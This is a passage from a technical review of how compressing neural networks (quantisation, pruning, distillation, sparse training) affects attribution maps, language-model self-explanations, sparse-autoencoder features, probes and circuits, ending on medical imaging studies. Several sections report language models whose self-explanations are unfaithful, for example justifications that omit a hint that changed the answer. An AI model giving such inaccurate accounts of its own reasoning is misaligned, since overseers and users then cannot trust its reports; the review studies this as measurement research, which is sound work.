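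| DenseNet161 | 0.977 / 0.975 | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.799 / 0.780 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 / 0.958 | 0.963 / 0.831 | 0.692 / 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 / 0.715 | 0.825 / 0.556 | 0.432 / 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.384 / 0.284 | 0.168 / 0.146 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 / 0.593 | 0.228 / 0.109 | 0.143 / 0.128 |

Two random selections of a fifth of the pixels would overlap by about 0.11 (0.04/0.36). By that standard, LIME's explanations of EfficientNet-B0 before and after quantisation had almost nothing in common, although accuracy fell only slightly across the study.

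The choice of network mattered more than the number of bits. Rabbi and colleagues attribute DenseNet's robustness to its many connections between layers and EfficientNet's sensitivity to the way it scales its layers, but a comparison of five networks that differ in many respects can't establish either cause. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 are also the two smallest of the five, so they may have fewer spare weights to compensate for rounding errors. Rabbi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kerkouri and colleagues that also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive, though to quantisation-aware training. In that study the small SqueezeNet was robust, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation.

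Some of the disagreement under LIME could be noise, because LIME alters the picture at random. Running it twice on the same unquantised network would show how much.

The quantised networks' maps could be faithful to those networks despite low agreement with the original maps. Rabbi and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring parts of each picture first and recording how fast the network's confidence fell. They also started from a blurred picture and restored the same parts first, recording how fast confidence rose. A larger gap between the insertion and deletion scores indicates a more faithful map. With Grad-CAM, the gap for DenseNet161 was 0.368 before quantisation and 0.364 at 4 bits. The gap changed more with LIME, falling from 0.425 to 0.336 at 4 bits for VGG19 and rising from 0.056 to 0.125 for MobileNetV2, although Rabbi and colleagues describe faithfulness as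 preserved throughout.

The Grad-CAM maps differed most on pictures that the original network classified correctly and the quantised network got wrong. On these pictures, the average correlations between the two maps were negative for every network, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the quantised network relied on different parts of the picture. But with only two classes, evidence for steak is largely evidence against pizza. If each map explains its own network's answer, changing the answer from one class to the other would produce a negative correlation even if both networks responded to the same regions.

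In the 2025 workshop paper *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi looked for the layers responsible for changes in attribution maps. They quantised VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 to 4 bits one layer at a time, starting from the input, and compared the maps for 500 ImageNet photographs after each step. Agreement with the original maps generally fell as they quantised more layers. LRP maps stayed closer to the originals than those from Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The largest activation errors arose in the middle or later layers, but they found that errors from the early layers did more harm to the maps.

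They suggest keeping the early layers at higher precision. That is worth trying, but their experiment always quantised those layers first, when the maps still matched the original model's and had the most room to change. Quantising each layer alone, with the others at full precision, would be a fairer test.

### Pruned networks that stay recognisable

The best-known evidence that pruning leaves explanations intact comes from *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019). Frankle and Bau looked for units inside a ResNet-50 that respond to things people can name, rather than drawing attribution maps. Their method, network dissection, marks where a unit responds most strongly in a large set of pictures and compares these places with areas that people have labelled as colours, textures, objects or scenes. A unit counts as recognisable if its marked area and some concept's area overlap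 by more than 5%.

Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. Pruning did not increase the number of recognisable units, which held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained and then declined gradually along with accuracy. The paper's summary puts the limit at more than 90% of weights removed, roughly where the decline becomes noticeable.

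The total can stay steady while individual units change, just as accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. At 89% sparsity, nearly 80% of the originally recognisable units were still recognisable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. So only about 56% of the originally recognisable units kept their concept. Some of the others might have changed anyway, because the networks repeated almost all of their training.

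*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) also found no significant link between pruning and interpretability in another network, GoogLeNet. However, networks with extremely low accuracy could still score highly on the paper's automatic interpretability measure, so a steady score is weak evidence that pruning preserves interpretability.

Other researchers report that light pruning makes maps clearer. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes to between 10% and 70% sparsity. Its accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. They measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index:

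G = 1 − 2 Σ_k (φ_(k)/‖φ‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

Here d is the number of pixels, φ_(k) is the k-th smallest absolute score, and ‖φ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute scores. G is 0 when every pixel has the same absolute score and close to 1 when only one pixel among many has a nonzero score.

Concentration rose with pruning and peaked at about 10% sparsity for plain gradient maps and 20% for Integrated Gradients. Suwal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and recording how fast accuracy fell. By this test, plain gradient maps were most faithful at 20% sparsity, while Integrated Gradients improved only above 30% and did best at 50–70%. But the visual concepts the network used to recognise parachutes had begun to blur at 30%, and by 70% most of them mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, text or structures. The concept analysis relied on visual judgement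 and covered one class.

*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of traffic signs, concluded that pruning 10–20% of a network makes its maps sparser and more faithful. The study's measurements don't support the claim about sparsity. For networks pruned after training, the Gini index changed by at most 0.01 in the main experiments, and some networks pruned before training had much more diffuse maps. The impression of sparser maps came from looking at examples. Faithfulness appeared to improve on American signs, where pruned networks lost accuracy faster as the researchers removed high-scoring pixels, but on German signs the accuracy curves for plain gradient maps overlapped.

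*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) also measured how much attribution maps overlap with objects in PASCAL VOC, but its results differed from those of Park and colleagues. In two ResNets, overlap stayed steady or rose as pruning lowered accuracy. The paper also reports "sweet spots" where both overlap and accuracy improved, at 15% sparsity for ResNet18 and 25.8% for ResNet50. A few such peaks could easily be chance, given the many sparsity levels and several measures tested. In one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, overlap generally fell for Integrated Gradients maps but held steady for maps of the transformer's attention weights.

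### Four measures that can disagree

These studies measure four different properties of attribution maps: agreement with the original model's map, overlap with the object, concentration, and faithfulness. If a model scores a picture for "wolf" by adding up contributions from four patches, those contributions are a perfectly faithful explanation of the score.

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
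| Wolf's head | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wolf's body | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0 |
| Share of the map on the wolf | 70% | 20% |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Fall in score when the top patch is removed | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The compressed model's map has shifted away from the wolf, and its cosine similarity to the original model's map is only 0.52. But it is far more concentrated and would score twice as high for faithfulness on a deletion test. Both maps describe their own models exactly, and the compressed model is worse because it now relies on the snow.

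EfficientNet-B0 shows a similar split in practice. After 8-bit quantisation, the brightest fifths of its Grad-CAM maps overlapped with those of the original model by only 0.473, which suggests that quantisation disrupted the explanations. However, the gap between insertion and deletion scores rose from 0.243 to 0.309, which suggests an improvement.

Much of the conflict between the studies comes from their use of different measures. Strong compression lowered agreement between the maps in nearly every network tested for it, with DenseNet161 the clearest exception. Frankle and Bau found that the number of recognisable units held steady, which doesn't contradict this, because they didn't test whether each prediction still relied on the same parts of the picture. The studies still disagree on overlap and faithfulness.

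The amount of retraining is a likely reason for the difference in overlap. Cassano and colleagues repeated the full ImageNet training after every round of pruning, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned networks for a much shorter time. Suwal and colleagues' traffic-sign paper describes a 2024 study by Tan in which removing the least important neurons without any retraining could make explanations collapse while the predictions stayed the same. Nobody has yet tested the effect of retraining directly by varying only its length.

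High overlap doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, either. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, that the unpruned ResNet50 labelled a sturgeon. As they pruned more of the network, the label changed to chameleon and then to Komodo dragon, and the maps increasingly emphasised the scales and the pattern of a net. The scales are on the fish, so a map centred on them could score well on overlap.

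Retraining again seems to matter for faithfulness. Khalid and colleagues also measured agreement and faithfulness in their chest X-ray and skin-lesion networks, at sparsities up to 95%. With GraSP, a pruning method designed to preserve the gradients that training relies on, the maps differed from the original network's even at the lowest sparsity, but remained about equally faithful at almost every sparsity. With magnitude pruning, agreement and faithfulness both held up at low sparsity and collapsed at high sparsity. But they trained the GraSP networks after pruning and did not retrain the magnitude-pruned ones, so the difference may not be due to which weights each method removed. Neither measure was consistently worse for rare conditions, although accuracy usually was.

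Khalid and colleagues attribute the collapse to vanishing gradients. After magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity, at least 99% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were below 0.0001, while most of the feature maps' entries were still clearly above zero. But small gradients alone can't make a map collapse. Dividing both weights in the bicycle example by 1,000 would make the map fainter, but rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, as they do, would restore the original map. The gradients must also have changed relative to one another or vanished completely.

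Tests that delete parts of a picture can make a fragile model's attribution maps look better than they are. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer to 70% and 90% sparsity with Wanda and then trained it further. When Zhang deleted high-scoring pixels, confidence fell faster in the pruned models than in the original, which would normally count as evidence of better maps. But it also fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, because the pruned models had become more fragile. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 for the original model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%, so the maps had become less informative.

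Suwal and colleagues didn't test a random order, so the steeper falls they found may partly reflect fragile networks. This matters less at 10–20% sparsity than at 90%, but it leaves only weak evidence that pruning makes explanations clearer.

### How much two originals differ

Even without compression, two networks of the same design can produce different maps. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained InceptionV3 networks under every attribution method it tested. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap between the maps and the areas experts marked varied substantially across five training runs on chest X-rays that differed only in their random starting weights.

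*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared saliency maps from networks trained to detect glaucoma on five different selections of the data. For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlation between two networks' maps was generally between 0 and 0.25, and it was higher for ResNet50 and Xception.

The Grad-CAM correlation of 0.958 for VGG19 at 4 bits is very high compared with that range. The tasks and attribution methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that quantizing a trained VGG19 changes its maps far less than training a second one would. The LIME correlations of 0.11 to 0.23 for EfficientNet-B0 are about as low as those between separately trained networks.

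Comparing separately trained networks matters most for distillation and for pruning with long retraining, because both involve a lot of training, during which the network can come to rely on different evidence. The attribution maps of Park and colleagues' distilled student had a cosine similarity of 0.563 with its teacher's. If the maps of two separately trained teachers were about as similar, the difference would not be due to distillation. The fall in the maps' overlap with the objects is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on which original is used for comparison, but an average over several training runs would be more convincing.

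Single maps may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how strongly different models' maps score the same regions over many images. Its main results stayed stable between training runs, even though individual maps can vary. An auditor could use such averages to look for a general shift towards the background, but they would do little to explain a single decision, such as a credit refusal.

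### Tidy maps and understandable models

An attribution map may look tidy but have very little to do with the network it is meant to explain. One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists two popular methods that fail this test, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that their output resembles that of an edge detector. Maps from such a method would agree closely before and after almost any compression, because the edges in an image don't depend on the network's weights. Cassano and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM as one of their methods, so their results for it should count for less.

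Zhang tested more directly whether a pruned model is easier to understand. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched for a class circuit, a small set of the model's internal components that could reproduce its decisions about that class with all other components fixed at their average values. If pruning simplified the model's reasoning, these circuits should contain fewer components or share fewer with other classes.

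Pruning barely changed the share of components in the average circuit, which was 15.0% in the original model and 15.8% in the pruned models at both 70% and 90% sparsity. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The remaining weights also fell into more clearly separated groups, so someone looking only at the weights would have concluded that the model had become simpler. Zhang studied two closely related transformers, and a model trained with few weights from the start might behave differently.

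Zhang also gave the original model the same further training without pruning it. A score for how well individual neurons distinguished between classes was 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 after pruning to 70% and retraining, and 0.773 after the further training alone. Without this control, pruning would seem to have lowered the score, when the further training was responsible. Most of the studies of pruning and explanations described above have no such control.

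The circuits also helped locate the damage from pruning. Zhang pruned the original model to 70% in one step without retraining, then restored the deleted weights inside one class's circuit, which made up a few per cent of the weights in the model's main layers. Pruning had cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and this repair brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

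Classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, even after retraining. The rank correlation was about 0.4, which is too weak to predict the drop in accuracy for any particular class but could help an engineer decide which classes to test first.

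## Whether compressed language models can still be explained

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer. This self-explanation may sound convincing without describing what produced the answer, so researchers test its quality and faithfulness separately. They can also examine the model's neurons and circuits, usually with tools built for the original model. Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits usually changes self-explanations less than switching to a different model does. Results for the tools that examine neurons and circuits are more mixed, and at 4 bits some no longer detect most of what they measured in the original model.

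### How to test a self-explanation

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compared six models of 7 to 72 billion weights with versions quantised to 4 or 8 bits using GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. They used five datasets and two kinds of self-explanation, written justifications and counterfactual examples. A counterfactual example is a lightly edited input that should change the model's answer, such as a film review with "brilliant" replaced by "dull".

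They scored the quality of the justifications by their similarity to human ones and by the errors another language model found in them. For counterfactuals, they recorded how often the edit changed the model's answer, how fluent the text was and how much of it the model had rewritten. They also used the first measure to test faithfulness, since an edit that leaves the answer unchanged misidentifies what the answer depends on.

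They tested the faithfulness of the justifications in two ways. The biasing-feature test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the justification doesn't mention it, the justification counts as unfaithful. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the justification. It scores 1 if the two patterns match and −1 if they are opposite.

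A weakness of the biasing-feature test is that it gives a lower score to a model that is easier to influence, even if the model's explanations mention the hint no less often when it changes an answer. Suppose a hint changes the original model's answers to 10 questions in 100 and the quantised model's answers to 14, and neither model's explanations ever mention it. The score falls from 90% to 86%.

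### Small average losses and a few large ones

Wang and colleagues report that quantisation lowered the quality of explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9% on average. GPTQ at 8 bits preserved accuracy best, AWQ preserved explanation quality best, and bitsandbytes at 8 bits preserved faithfulness best.

The table gives the share of justifications that passed the biasing-feature test on eSNLI, which asks how two sentences are related, as MultiNLI does.

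| Model | Original | bitsandbytes, 8 bits | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.2% | 91.2% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 41.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.0% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.6% | 47.2% | 56.6% | 50.8% | 42.4% |
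| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 77.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 88.6% |

Across the three datasets with justifications, the average fall on this test was 3.4 percentage points, or 1.6 points without one model, the 14-billion-weight Qwen with 4-bit GPTQ. That model's accuracy on eSNLI rose from 69.5% to 78.5% and its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895, so neither measure revealed its collapse on this test.

Many of the other differences are small enough to be noise. The eSNLI scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which fits a test of 500 questions. If 8% of the verdicts (40) flipped in random directions, the score would typically move by √40/500, or 1.3 points, so a change of less than about 2.5 points means little by itself. For the two largest Qwen models, 29 of the 30 changes across the three datasets were smaller than that.

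Still, scores fell in 58 of the 84 comparisons and rose in only 23, so quantisation probably does tend to lower them. However, the comparisons are not independent, because all the quantised versions of a model are compared with the same original. If that original scored well by luck, every version would appear worse.

Explanations did not always get worse with fewer bits. Llama 3 70B lost 9 to 11 points on all three datasets with bitsandbytes at 8 bits, but nothing with AWQ at 4 bits. The 8-bit version's accuracy on eSNLI also fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. Rounding to 8 bits is much finer than rounding to 4, so a fault in that version or its set-up seems more likely than a general effect of lower precision.

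Some quantised models wrote better explanations. On HealthFC, a set of health claims to check, quantising Qwen 32B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes brought its justifications closer to the human ones, raising its score from −8.17 to −6.06 (higher is better). On eSNLI, the same quantisation lowered the score from −7.68 to −10.50. Wang and colleagues suggest that quantisation may sometimes help by simplifying a model's language, but gains that reverse on another dataset are weak evidence for this.

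The result for counterfactuals is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports an average fall in faithfulness of 1.5%, but in the paper's tables the rate of changed answers fell only on film reviews, by 2.9 points. It rose by 0.2 points on eSNLI and by 1.6 points on news articles. A higher rate doesn't always mean the explanations are more faithful, because a model whose answers change easily will also pass this test more often.

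### What readers thought

Wang and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate explanations from three of the Qwen models on a five-point scale. The paper reports that trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%, but its table of ratings shows larger drops. Averaged over the three models, the trust rating fell 19% for counterfactuals, from 3.90 to 3.16, and 11% for justifications, from 3.42 to 3.05.

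Each type of explanation from each model version received only about 30 ratings, so the individual figures are rough. For example, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen 32B scored higher than its original on the coherence of justifications (3.60 against 3.41). But the drop for counterfactuals is large and consistent enough across the three models to take seriously. Language models used as judges did not reproduce the human ratings, so they are a poor substitute for human raters here.

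The raters saw only the text, so they could not tell whether an explanation was faithful. They would probably have trusted a model more if it had written smoother but less truthful explanations.

### Unfaithful before compression

Self-explanations are often unfaithful even without compression. The uncompressed Llama 3 8B failed the biasing-feature test on 47% of eSNLI questions, compared with 4% for the uncompressed Qwen 72B. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the models to name the words that mattered most to their answers. The uncompressed models passed the faithfulness test only 36% to 62% of the time, and quantisation lowered this by an average of 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

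For a fixed amount of memory, a larger quantised model may therefore be the better choice. Qwen 32B at 4 bits uses about as much memory as Qwen 7B at 16 bits, and it did better on the biasing-feature test on all three datasets, whichever 4-bit method was used. However, its justifications were often less like the human ones, so the choice depends on whether faithfulness or human-like wording matters more.

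### Neurons that look unchanged

Because self-explanations are unreliable, researchers also study the model's internal activity. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found little sign that quantizing models to 4 or 8 bits disrupts this activity. Among other things, they measured the share of dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero across a whole dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, this share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

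The number of neurons that contributed strongly to predictions changed more, but in no consistent direction. At 4 bits it rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral 7B. Like Frankle and Bau's tally of recognisable units, these counts don't show whether the same neurons contributed strongly before and after compression.

### Sparse autoencoders fitted to the original

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and ideally each one stands for a single concept. If x is the vector of activations, the SAE computes

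h = σ(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where h holds the strengths of the features, σ is an activation function and x̂ is the reconstruction. A common training objective is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. SAEs are expensive to train, so it matters whether one fitted to the original model still works after compression.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the original and quantised versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same text and passed both sets of activations through the original's sparse autoencoder (SAE). Duan counted a feature as surviving if its strengths in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9, and as lost if the correlation was below 0.5.

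| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | In between | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than the original, yet almost a fifth of its features no longer counted as surviving.

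A simple model of rounding error explains why features fade gradually. If a feature has variance S and rounding adds an independent error with variance E, the correlation is

√( S / (S + E) )

The feature survives as long as its error variance, E, is less than about 23% of its own variance, S. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, which roughly quadruples E. If E is 1% of S at 8 bits, the feature's correlation is 0.995 at 8 bits, 0.93 at 6 bits and 0.53 at 4 bits. Weak features should therefore be lost first, and they were. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with only 5% in the bottom quarter.

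The 4-bit result is probably too pessimistic for models in real use. Duan used simple rounding with one step size per output channel, whereas GPTQ and AWQ are designed to limit the damage. Few engineers would accept a 46% rise in perplexity. The 8-bit result is more reassuring because even simple rounding left 99% of the features intact.

Results for pruning are more encouraging. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to 50% sparsity with Wanda. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model performed only slightly worse overall than one trained on the pruned model. The original model's SAE scored higher, 0.852 against 0.824, on one test of whether Gemma still made the same predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its attention output.

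But an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still means the same thing, or that the model still works. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, conclude that SAEs remain usable on models pruned with Wanda up to 50% sparsity. In their leading example, Gemma 3 1B, the share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but pruning ruined the model's predictions, raising its perplexity from 64 to 34,020.

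Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and matched their features with those of the original model's SAE. Rarely active features survived far more often than common ones. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity with magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features but preserves specialised ones.

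Shared starting weights may be a simpler explanation. Two SAEs that started from different random weights shared fewer than 4% of their features, even when both were trained on the same model. The comparisons across sparsities used the same random seed, so the paired SAEs probably started from identical weights. A rarely active feature changes little during training, so it could match its counterpart mainly because neither had moved far from those weights. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would settle this.

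### Probes and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether a user is trying to extract private information. *NeuroFilter* (2026) found that such probes were largely unaffected by the choice between 4, 8 and 16 bits. Fine-tuning the model disrupted them more, and the paper recommends retraining the probes afterwards. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studied much milder changes in precision and found that the precision used to train a probe made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. Probes may be sturdier than SAE features because a probe combines many activations to detect one strong signal, so some rounding errors cancel out.

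In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 and examined a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. The circuit identifies who receives something. For example, if a sentence names Ann and Tom and ends with "Tom gave a drink to", the next word should be "Ann".

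Removing half of the attention heads deleted the circuit's output stage, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 45.7%, close to guessing. Removing 30% of the neurons elsewhere in the network left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place, but the ones that should have copied "Ann" now mostly attended to "Tom", and accuracy fell to 17.7%. An auditor who only checked that the circuit's parts were present would have concluded that it was intact.

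The researchers warn that perplexity can miss this failure, because another pruned model had higher perplexity but a less distorted circuit. But perplexity rose from 11.5 to 74.6 in the model with the reversed circuit, an increase any engineer would notice. They attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, which is also doubtful because their method removes the neurons with the smallest weights.

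Damage to a circuit doesn't always reach the output. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same task in the Pythia models, where other components partly make up for damaged heads. They measured the model's preference for the right name in logits and split the effect of damage as follows:

harm at the output = lost support − repair by the rest of the model

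After losing 0.5 logits of support for the answer, the 410-million-weight model recovered 0.55 and ended up slightly better than before. The 12-billion-weight model recovered only about 0.12, leaving a net loss of 0.38. Much of the difference comes from attention heads that normally lower the answer's logit, but lower it less when support for the answer weakens. These heads subtracted 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less to regain from them.

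Quantising the heads also triggered repair. In the small model, a deliberately poor 4-bit method reduced the support from ten heads by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54 logits. A compressed model can therefore give the same answer through a different computation, which would make an explanation based on the original model's circuit inaccurate.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression which barely affects small models can harm large ones. That holds if these heads are damaged equally in small and large models, but ordinary compression may not do that. In Marie and Fujita's translation tests, larger models usually lost less quality when compressed.

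### Sparsity that makes a model readable

Pruning a trained model leaves fewer connections to trace, but doesn't necessarily make the model easier to understand. Zhang found that pruning vision transformers after training doesn't necessarily reduce the number of components behind each decision. Training a model to be sparse from the start has given better results.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models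 that predicted code equally well.

One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records which kind it was, and an attention head copies that information to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did so in both the full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a tidy diagram of the circuit.

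An invented example shows why the timing of sparsity matters. Let q be 1 when a quotation mark is open, and let d be the depth of a list. Computing the output requires only q.

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | q + d | q − d | ½ × neuron 1 + ½ × neuron 2 = q |
| Ordinary, then pruned | q + d | q − d | ½ × neuron 1 = ½q + ½d |
| Trained with one connection to the output | q | d | 1 × neuron 1 = q |

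The ordinary network mixes the two concepts and uses its second connection to cancel d. Pruning that connection leaves the concepts mixed, so list depth affects the output. Training a network with only one connection from the start favours giving q its own neuron. Further training could in principle move a pruned network towards the same arrangement, but it would have to reorganise its earlier layers first.

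Real networks have many such mixtures. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes the resulting interference weights, which link concepts that have no useful connection. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that sparse training is a straightforward way to rule them out. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

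These models differ from Zhang's in sparsity as well as timing. Zhang kept at least 1 weight in 10, a hundred times the share kept in OpenAI's sparsest models. The OpenAI team also measured circuit size by counting connections, and by that count Zhang's pruned circuits had shrunk too.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) is a replication that measured circuit size by counting nodes. On two of three tasks, models trained to be sparse had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

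Drori also found that the extraction method can produce misleading circuits. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people in a sentence had the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits almost never did. They relied on a shortcut that worked only on the examples used to extract them. Drori mostly replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas the OpenAI team used their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. These failures come from the extraction method, so they don't show that sparse training itself fails.

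Unlike compression, sparse training also increases the computing power a model needs. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another coding task had a weaker effect.

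## Healthcare: diagnosis from images and records

Many hospitals can't send patient records to an outside cloud service, so any language model they use has to run on their own hardware. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) gives this as the main reason for compressing medical language models. Other researchers propose compression for smaller equipment. *A review of lightweight convolutional neural networks for ultrasound signal classification* discusses it for ultrasound systems, and *OrdPrune-KD* applies it to grading diabetic eye disease on medical devices.

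These are proposals, and a good laboratory result doesn't guarantee that a compressed model will run in a hospital. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), models tolerated simulated 8-bit rounding, which saves no memory, but an 8-bit method that does save memory failed on two models with 70 billion weights.

All the experiments below used stored data or written test questions. None followed patients whose doctors relied on a compressed model, and none attributed patient harm to compression. The lack of reported harm is weak reassurance, because to make that link an investigator would have to find out that the device ran a compressed model and then run the original on the same case.

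### Rare diseases on chest X-rays

The most detailed medical study of pruning is *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* by Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023). They used two collections of chest X-rays, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 112,120 images and 20 possible labels, and MIMIC-CXR with 257,018 images and 19 labels. Some labels had fewer than 100 training images and others had more than 70,000. For each collection, they trained 30 ResNet-50 networks and removed between 5% and 95% of the weights, starting with the smallest.

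Average precision across all the diseases first fell significantly at 65% sparsity on the NIH images and 60% on MIMIC-CXR, and fell steeply beyond that. Rarer diseases generally lost a fifth of their average precision at lower sparsity than common ones did. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency in training and the sparsity at which it lost that fifth was 0.61 for the NIH images and 0.93 for MIMIC-CXR. Rarer diseases also lost more at 95% sparsity, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

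As with Khalid and colleagues' X-rays, chance could explain some of the early falls for rare diseases, which have few test images. Using 30 networks averages out differences in training, but all 30 were tested on the same few images of each rare disease. The direction of the result is still believable because it appears in both collections.

Diseases that often occur together lost precision in more similar ways. Holste and colleagues measured how far apart two diseases' curves of loss against sparsity were, and fitted

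D = 0.27 + 0.21f − 0.05c − 0.31fc

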